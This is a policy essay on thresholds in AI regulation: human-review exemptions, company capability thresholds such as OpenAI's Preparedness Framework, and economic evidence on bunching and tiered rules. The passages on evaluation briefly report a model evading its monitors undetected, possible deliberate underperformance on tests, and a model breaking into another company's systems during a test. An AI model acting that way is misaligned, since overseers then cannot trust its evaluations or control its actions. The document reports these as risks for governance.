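Overall, the radiologists agreed with the software most of the time, which would also happen if they were carefully reviewing good software. An agreement rate means little without the software's error rate. If a tool is right 97% of the time and the reviewer corrects every mistake, they will agree on 97% of cases. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, a reviewer with the same agreement rate has corrected at most three of the 20 wrong answers in every 100 cases. A regulator could tell these reviewers apart by inserting some known errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

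Human review sometimes works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also judge a score against information of their own, including the caller's account.

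This was a real workplace with real consequences, unlike the medical experiments, so it deserves considerable weight, but it is only one agency. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped in tasks where the people were better than the AI, and hurt where the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the software does not, and a legal definition that only requires a human somewhere in the process does not distinguish those cases from the rest.

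### California's reviewer

California's privacy agency has a stricter definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that uses personal information to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. To stay outside the rules, a business must have a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). An employee who clicks "approve" without looking does not meet these requirements.

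The agency first proposed a wider rule that also covered software that substantially helps a human decide. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the agency was exceeding its powers and that opt-out rights should cover only significant decisions "made without human involvement". Governor Newsom also urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, and the approved version excludes decisions with qualifying human involvement, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

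A purely nominal reviewer would not meet California's conditions, so they improve on a rule that any human presence satisfies. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment would have met all of them, because they understood the ratings, had the mammogram in front of them and could choose any answer. Even so, the least experienced accepted or missed most of the wrong suggestions. A business that meets the conditions also falls entirely outside the rules on automated decisions, and it normally judges for itself whether it has met them.

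### Colorado's move from scope to duty

Colorado has made human review a legal duty rather than grounds for an exemption. Its 2024 AI Act would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, meaning roughly that they helped make the decision and could change its outcome. That law never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

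The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. The second condition may be harder to prove than the old condition, because a system could be capable of changing outcomes without having changed the one in question. But the definition counts ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome, so most hiring tools should be covered.

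If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Supplying such a reviewer at the start does not exempt a company from the law if the software still influences the result.

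Legislators accepted lighter duties in exchange for this breadth. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law drops the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, along with its duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

The difference in wording matters most in ordinary office practice. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants. A recruiter sees each score next to the CV, spends about 20 seconds on each applicant and follows the tool's suggestion 97% of the time. Company policy gives the score and the CV equal weight.

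| Test | Does it cover this tool? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Probably not | The stated weights are equal, and the recruiter has no earlier conclusion to overrule |
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA judgment | Plausibly | How strongly the recruiter draws on the score |
| California | Unclear | Whether 20 seconds is enough to analyse the score and the CV |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Very probably | Whether the score is more than trivial and affects the outcome |

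### The spreadsheet objection

Businesses object that a definition wide enough to cover this recruiter would also cover much of ordinary office work. A manager who sorts the sales team by revenue and promotes the person at the top has used a computer to make an important decision about someone. California's earlier draft included a similar example of a business using a spreadsheet analysis to decide whom to promote. The final text omits it, though an article in the National Law Review argues that a spreadsheet can still count if it replaces human decision-making.

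If every sorted list required an annual audit, the audits would be absurdly expensive, and applicants would get so many notices that they would stop reading them. Legislators have mostly responded by excluding particular tools. New York's law excludes spreadsheets and calculators, among other tools, and the city's rules cover only techniques in which a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights. Colorado excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models.

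Laws that exclude simple technology can also miss harm. A formula that rejects everyone with a six-month gap in employment needs no machine learning, but it could disadvantage many mothers. New York's rules would not cover it because a person chose the criterion. Colorado's exclusion probably would not exempt it, because the formula rejects people automatically and requires no human analysis.

Colorado's light duties also weaken the objection there, since a company can give the first notice through a prominent public posting.

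Software that prepares information for a human is harder to classify. Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But if a language model condenses a ten-page application to five lines and leaves out the applicant's best qualification, the recruiter may reject a good candidate without seeing a score or recommendation. A careful reviewer could catch the omission by reading the original, but that would take most of the time the tool was meant to save.

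## Capability thresholds set by AI companies

Several AI companies have tried to define danger directly, through capability thresholds, instead of using proxies such as training compute, company revenue or a human's sign-off. A threshold might be the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

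In the table of ten invented models, a capability threshold like this could cover B, which is small and dangerous, and exclude I, which is large and harmless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's main safety policy "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". That policy also covers distilled models that prove unexpectedly capable. But a company's promise binds only that company, so a start-up that distils somebody else's model and has adopted no policy is not bound by any such threshold.

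### From a described ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model. Before testing, it sets a score on each test that would suggest the model has reached a capability level, and calls this score an indicative threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for slower and deeper evidence, such as a laboratory study. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

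Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs protection against theft during development, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, contains similar lines for biological and chemical weapons.

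| Company and line | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, without human direction |
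| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require |

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, reported that an update added a level for "harmful manipulation". In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, saying the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. An extremely persuasive model could therefore reach a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework for a capability that OpenAI's framework no longer covers, although OpenAI still has other rules against political manipulation.

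OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might fall short of that definition but still meet California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What the tests can detect

OpenAI describes its automated tests as measures of "proxies" for the ability in question. The tests are therefore indirect, as compute thresholds are, but a regulator can learn more about biological danger from a model's answers to virology questions than from a count of the operations used to train it.

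OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, gives results on four tests for High biological ability. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer, so the last column counts every refusal as correct to give an upper bound on the model's score.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
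|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how (multiple choice) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra is above the threshold on the practical know-how test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly. The adjusted score is 54 because it also counts as correct the 16 questions that Astra left unanswered or only partly answered. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. If it had done equally well on the 16, it would have passed the threshold, so the unadjusted score probably understates its ability.

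OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what users might eventually get out of a model, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. Test design can also cause underestimates. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this on evaluations without being detected.

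Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thought prior exposure might have inflated the score, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

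Tests also stop being useful once every new model passes them. OpenAI believes that two of its four High biology tests may have reached that point. Anthropic (2026) called the result a "zone of ambiguity" when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, however. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to measure the risk, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

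### Attackers who still need a human

Several of these thresholds, like the SAE levels, depend on whether the model works alone. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking, including by automating attacks or automating the discovery and use of software flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automated their work. Because the definition says "including", OpenAI could still count a model that only boosts humans as High. It would be harder to count that model as Critical, because both conditions for that threshold describe a model that acts with little or no human direction.

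OpenAI's tests follow that wording. When its experts assessed Astra, they supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. The company noted that in most research of this kind, a person points the AI agent towards promising code and away from dead ends. A model that needed one expert hint a day could fail the test and still make a skilled criminal group much more dangerous. It would be an intermediate system like a Level 2 car, except that the human would be trying to cause harm.

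### When a company cannot rule it out

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already accounted for some uncertainty about a model's abilities. Under the version in force from May of that year, a model could keep the lighter safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was well short of the thresholds, and one that might have crossed them did not qualify.

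That month Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, which include filters that block content useful for chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security against theft. The company has explained that in cases like this, its models had clearly approached a threshold but it was unsure whether they had passed it, so it took the same precautions as for a clear crossing. Anthropic found the burden reasonable, which made the precautions easier to take. It also found that, because it was uncertain, it had only a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

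OpenAI has used the High level in a similar way. It began strengthening safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High in biology. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra passed three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily" and said laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

Anthropic applied only some of its above-threshold requirements to Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required a company report on the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own once the model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway, as it had promised when it released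 the previous version. Writing a report is much less burdensome than halting training, so Anthropic could impose this duty below the threshold without having to settle exactly where the threshold lay.

Some near misses hardly matter because another threshold already applies. Astra solved 32 of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, which left it below the indicative threshold for High in self-improvement. But reaching High in that area would only have required stronger security, which Astra already needed because of its biological and cyber abilities.

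Falling short of the Critical threshold in biology made much more difference, because reaching it could have stopped development. On one of the four tests, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus's protein shell would package. Its predictions correlated with laboratory results at 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI set on expert advice. A cautious panel might have chosen 0.5, which Astra would have passed. Astra was much further from the thresholds on the other three tests, so the four results together support OpenAI's conclusion that it had not reached Critical better than the one close result does alone. OpenAI has nevertheless begun preparing for a model that does reach Critical, including by holding a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders.

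### Astra and the Critical line in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI immediately tightened security, paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity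 it covers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with more limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI's experts gave it a widely used browser to attack. Astra developed a working attack in 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then adapted it to the official version in 12 more. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have relied on that result to keep Astra below the threshold, but it chose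 the stricter classification.

This is the best evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does before it knows whether a model has reached that threshold. It also shows how much the company controls the timing. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. By then it already had a model that might have reached Critical. After the announcement it slowed or paused some work and continued the rest, and no outsider had the power to decide whether that was enough of a halt. By the time OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

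### Early-warning lines and buffers

A safety buffer puts the trigger below the level of ability that the company fears. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. If a dangerous ability would appear at 60 units, a sixfold buffer puts the trigger at 10. If the company retests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, a model that passes at 9.9 units gets its next test before 40, so the company should learn of the danger before the ability appears.

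Even with a buffer, a model at 9.9 gets lighter safeguards than a nearly identical one at 10.1. But the buffer reduces the harm done by a near miss, because a model just below the trigger is now far from the dangerous level. The drawback is that every model between 10 and 60 carries safeguards it doesn't yet need. This is worthwhile when the safeguard is a content filter, but harder to accept when it is a halt to development.

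A buffer also requires the company to know how quickly abilities grow. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because evaluation methods were not advanced enough to support a precise number. Its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It replaced the figure with a standard, "sufficiently far away", which can adapt to each model but gives outsiders no number to check.

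An early-warning threshold can make the increase in a company's duties less abrupt, but only if it carries duties of its own. In the same revision, Anthropic turned a threshold for models that can act autonomously into a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is similarly meant to give the company time to invest in security before a model reaches Critical. By contrast, OpenAI deleted its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in how the company worked.

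Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research shows how capable a model can be while staying below a threshold that has no buffer. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in AI. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold, because two years of progress happen in one.

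In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is crossed only if AI speeds up the overall rate of progress. If a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third of its usual pace, and AI systems doing research restored it to normal, AI would have tripled the rate compared with what it would have been otherwise, without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. That purpose is reasonable, but the abilities involved could become far more dangerous as soon as the shortage ended. The policy suggests that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter safeguards may be sensible, but it does not yet include them.

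### Companies as authors and judges

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewers publish their opinion but cannot block a release.

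Both companies' policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping risk at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Crossing one of the higher thresholds therefore no longer commits the company to every measure it thinks the threshold warrants.

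State laws that require safety frameworks still let each developer choose its own thresholds. This creates a poor incentive, because a company that sets precise and demanding thresholds is easier to catch breaking them than one that sets vague thresholds.

The companies can also keep their most ambitious commitments separate from their legal compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. It is unclear whether a regulator could penalise either company for departing only from its voluntary document.

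### The case for self-set thresholds

Anthropic argues that a company must prepare for risks that do not exist when it writes its policy but may emerge quickly afterward. It issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026, faster than legislatures usually amend laws. Such frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed a threshold to fix bad drafting or to keep an upcoming model from crossing it.

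The company also says its policy forced it to develop better filters against weapons content in order to meet its own requirements for release. Some other companies have built similar filters. California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks when they wrote their rules. By the time such frameworks became compulsory, developers had tried them and learned which parts were too rigid. This is a substantial argument for letting companies go first, but a weaker one for leaving them as the only judges.

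Anthropic defends its weaker commitments by arguing that a developer who pauses alone may leave AI development to those with the worst protections. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It added that the effect of the changes would depend on how Anthropic carried them out and how its competitors reacted.

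In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It does not claim that letting developers judge themselves is the best long-term arrangement.

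## Graduated definitions and behaviour at a threshold

When a legal definition imposes all its duties at a single threshold, companies have a reason to stay just below it. Economists have measured this behaviour in tax and employment law, where they can count almost everybody near the threshold. Their results help in judging whether a law would work better if its duties increased gradually, increased in several smaller steps, or began at a threshold that moves.

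### Notches and kinks

The total burden jumps at a notch, whereas at a kink it only starts to rise, or to rise faster, beyond the threshold. Most countries' income taxes have kinks, because a person who moves into a higher bracket pays the higher rate only on the income above the threshold.

Suppose complying with an AI law costs a developer $10 million as soon as its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Each further 10^24 operations is worth $2 million to the developer after it has paid for them, up to the size of model it planned. A developer that planned to go 3 × 10^24 over the line would gain $6 million and pay $10 million, so it does better to stop at the line. No developer gains by stopping within 5 × 10^24 above it. The width of this empty range is the jump in the burden divided by the value of each extra unit:

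$10 million ÷ $2 million per 10^24 operations = 5 × 10^24 operations

Now suppose the burden starts at zero and rises by $1 million for each 10^24 operations above the line.

| Operations above the line | Value of the extra compute | Net gain with a $10 million notch | Net gain with a sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | $2 million | −$8 million | $1 million |
| 3 × 10^24 | $6 million | −$4 million | $3 million |
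| 5 × 10^24 | $10 million | $0 | $5 million |
| 10 × 10^24 | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 15 × 10^24 | $30 million | $20 million | $15 million |

The empty range disappears, and the largest developers pay more than they did under the notch. But the scale has to rise slowly. If it rose by $3 million for each 10^24 operations, developers would lose money on every extra operation and would again stop at the threshold.

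The notch affects more developers if they can make up for the lost compute. Suppose a developer can recover the lost performance, through cleaner data or distillation, for $1 million per 10^24 operations avoided. Stopping at the line then saves money for any developer that planned to exceed it by less than 10 × 10^24 operations, which doubles the empty range. Those developers' models would be as capable as planned, and the developers would have none of the duties.

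### Tax notches in Pakistan

The clearest evidence comes from Pakistan, where the rate for each income-tax bracket applied to a person's whole income. In an invented example, the rate rises from 2% to 5% for incomes above 100,000 rupees. Someone earning 100,000 keeps 98,000, but someone earning 101,000 keeps only 95,950 and would have to earn about 103,160 to keep 98,000. Anyone earning between 100,000 and 103,160 could therefore have more money and more free time by earning 100,000.

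Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined all personal income tax returns filed in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Self-employed people clustered just below every notch, with fewer than expected just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Wage earners also bunched, but in smaller numbers, probably because they have less control over their declared income.

About 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed stayed in income ranges where they would have been better off earning less. Kleven and Waseem calculated that without whatever held these people back, bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. People who had filed before and people who seemed more financially sophisticated made this mistake less often, which points to ignorance and inattention as causes.

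In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one with kinks. For anyone who picked the cheaper option, each notch became two kinks at other incomes. The same population stopped bunching at the old notches, and the new kinks produced little or no bunching, which is good evidence that the jump in tax caused the crowding. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013), the published version, adds that notches provoke large responses even from people whose earnings are not very sensitive to tax rates.

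Pakistan also taxed people more heavily if more than half their income came from self-employment, and taxpayers bunched just below 50%. New York City's hiring rules have a similar threshold, since an employer's duties can depend on whether a score gets more weight than the interview. In both cases, someone near the threshold may be able to cross it by reclassifying something and changing little else.

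Frontier AI developers are more like Pakistan's self-employed than its wage earners, because they have lawyers, plan large training runs well in advance and control how many operations they use. But their behaviour also depends on how much they save by stopping below the threshold. If publishing the basic facts that Californian law requires costs a small developer $100,000, the empty range in the worked example shrinks to 5 × 10^22 operations, and hardly anyone would change a training run to avoid that cost.

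### French firms with 49 employees

France requires firms with 50 or more employees to create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about all their staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a bulge in the number of French firms just below that threshold between 1995 and 2007, and far fewer firms with exactly 50 employees than with 49. American firms showed no such bulge.

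Garicano and colleagues then used the sizes of French firms to estimate what the duties cost. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as firm size increases. French firms departed from this pattern near 50 employees, and there were fewer firms above that size than the pattern among smaller firms predicted. From these two departures, the researchers inferred that the duties were equivalent in cost to a 2.3% tax on labour.

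In their model, some productive firms stay at 49 employees instead of growing, and every firm above the line employs fewer people than it otherwise would. Lower demand for workers reduces wages, or causes unemployment where wages cannot fall. Small firms benefit because they can hire more cheaply and are exempt from the duties. Workers lose most, followed by large firms. The total loss is 3.4% of GDP if wages are as inflexible as the researchers think they are in France, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely.

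The drop at 50 employees can be counted directly, but the estimated loss depends on the model, as the difference between 3.4% and 1.3% shows. The model also treats the duties only as a cost, so it leaves out whatever employees gain from a works council or a safety committee. Employees of a firm that stops at 49 miss those benefits because their firm is just below the threshold, like people exposed to an AI model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

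### Whether AI developers already stop short

It is an open question whether AI developers are bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds. They noted that regulation could make developers less willing to release models above a threshold, but they did not test for bunching. Their data could not have revealed much of it anyway, because they fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

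Looking for bunching in AI models poses three problems that Pakistan's tax data did not. There are few models, with about 30 above 10^25 operations in April 2025. Outsiders also have to estimate most developers' compute, and two reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size could make a group of models at 9.9 × 10^24 operations appear anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 14 × 10^24, which would hide the bunching. Finally, the European Commission receives notifications only from developers above its threshold, so it would have to ask the others for their figures.

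A useful test would compare the number of models just below and just above 10^25 operations before and after August 2025, using developers' own figures. A shortage of models just above the line that appeared only after that date would be hard to explain except as a response to the threshold.

### Silicon Valley Bank

American banking law has tested graduated rules in a field where failure is expensive. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to impose stricter standards on bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories by size and other indicators, such as foreign business and reliance on short-term funding from financial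 markets.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It invested their deposits in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed it on 10 March. It had about $212 billion in assets.

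That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own role, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review put most of the blame on the bank's managers and on supervisors who were slow to act, but it also found that the higher threshold had delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. While the bank was in the category for smaller institutions, about eight people supervised it, and scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020. After it moved up a category, the team grew to 20.

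Supervisors were also reluctant to act on banks below the line. Given their instructions from policymakers, they did not want to seem to be applying large-bank standards early. An official worried about a case just below a threshold may therefore hold back because the law excludes it, even if they have some power to act.

The bank crossed $100 billion in June 2021, but the rules phased in, so some of the main duties did not yet apply to it when it failed. Supervisors were due to run its first stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe downturn, in 2024. Under the older rules, they would have run it in 2020.

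The Federal Reserve's review compares liquidity rules in a way that is particularly useful for judging tiers. One rule requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The table gives the bank's position as a share of what each version of the rule would have required.

| Date | Full rule, which the older thresholds would have applied | Reduced rule for the bank's new category |
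|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 99.3% | 102.1% |
| September 2022 | 73.2% | 102.5% |
| December 2022 | 90.8% | 103.1% |
| February 2023 | 82.6% | 102.5% |

A middle tier is of little use if its test is so lenient that the cases it was meant to find pass it. At the end of every month in the year before it collapsed, the bank would have failed the full rule and passed the reduced one. Neither rule actually applied to it. The reduced rule covered banks in its category only if they also had at least $50 billion in a measure of short-term funding. The bank reached that level in December 2022 and would not have had to comply until late 2023.

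The figures do not show that the old thresholds would have saved the bank. The shortfall in February 2023 was about $14 billion, small beside withdrawals of $40 billion in one day and a possible $100 billion the next. The Federal Reserve argued that the full rule might have led managers to run the bank differently beforehand. It also acknowledged that the bank might have deliberately kept its size and foreign business below the old thresholds, and that blame is hard to apportion from a single failure.

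The bank did break a different rule that applied to it, repeatedly failing its internal liquidity stress tests from July 2022. Supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter when they should have ordered immediate action. This supports the critics who think supervision mattered more than thresholds.

### The dispute over what the bank's failure proves

Michelle Bowman, then a governor of the central bank, disputed the review almost at once. In a May 2023 speech, she defended lighter rules for banks with less than $250 billion in assets (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman defends regulatory 'tailoring'*). A month later, she complained that the review was "the product of one board member" and that the other members had not reviewed it before publication (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the think tank American Action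 Forum, accepted that managers and supervisors had failed but named inflation and rising interest rates, rather than the 2018 reform, as the third main cause. A separate review by the central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)) found that supervision had not evolved as the failed bank became larger and more complex.

Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences and announced its first findings on 18 September 2026 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Starling blamed SVB's failure on a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and scattered decision-making, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. This preliminary stage reassesses three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026),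 *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

Senators had already objected to the choice of firm because it seemed closely connected to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They also pointed out that Bowman had voted for those changes.

Neither side is neutral, but both explanations can be true. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. If they did, the policy behind the higher thresholds may have contributed to the caution that the new review criticises. The delay was at least three years whoever is right, but the dispute affects how much we can assume supervising earlier would have achieved. Supervisors knew about serious weaknesses in 2022 and still failed to get them fixed in time.

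### Several tiers

A law can replace one large jump with several smaller ones, as California does by reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A common objection is that every tier creates a new jump. In the worked example, if the $10 million burden were split into five jumps of $2 million, at thresholds 5 × 10^24 operations apart, each would have an empty range 1 × 10^24 operations wide, and the five ranges together would be as wide as the original one.

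If developers' plans are spread evenly, tiers therefore lead as many developers to stop short of a threshold as a single notch does. But each developer cuts its training run by only a fifth as much on average, and avoids $2 million of precautions instead of $10 million. So the objection is right about how many companies are affected, but it overstates how much this matters.

Two of the ten invented models from the earlier table show the effect of adding tiers. F used 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's line of 10^25, and B used 2 × 10^24. Both are dangerous, but with that line alone neither has any special duties. A lighter tier at 5 × 10^24 would cover F but not B. Tiers above 10^25 would cover neither, which is the weakness of California's arrangement, since both of its tiers start at 10^26. A lower tier gives AI models below the main line some rules of their own, as UN Regulation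 171 does for driver assistance systems.

Each lower tier covers many more models. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 4 models had exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2023, 19 had exceeded 10^24, and 54 had exceeded 10^23. The real numbers at the lower levels were higher, because the database lists only notable models. A tier that reached B would need duties light enough to impose on dozens of harmless models as well.

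### Duties on a sliding scale

For some duties, a sliding scale can remove the sudden jump in requirements at a threshold. A law could require 100 hours of outside testing for each 10^24 operations above 5 × 10^24. F, with 9 × 10^24 operations, would then get 400 hours of testing, and a model with 11 × 10^24 would get 600. With a single threshold at 10^25, F might get no testing while the larger model got 1,000 hours.

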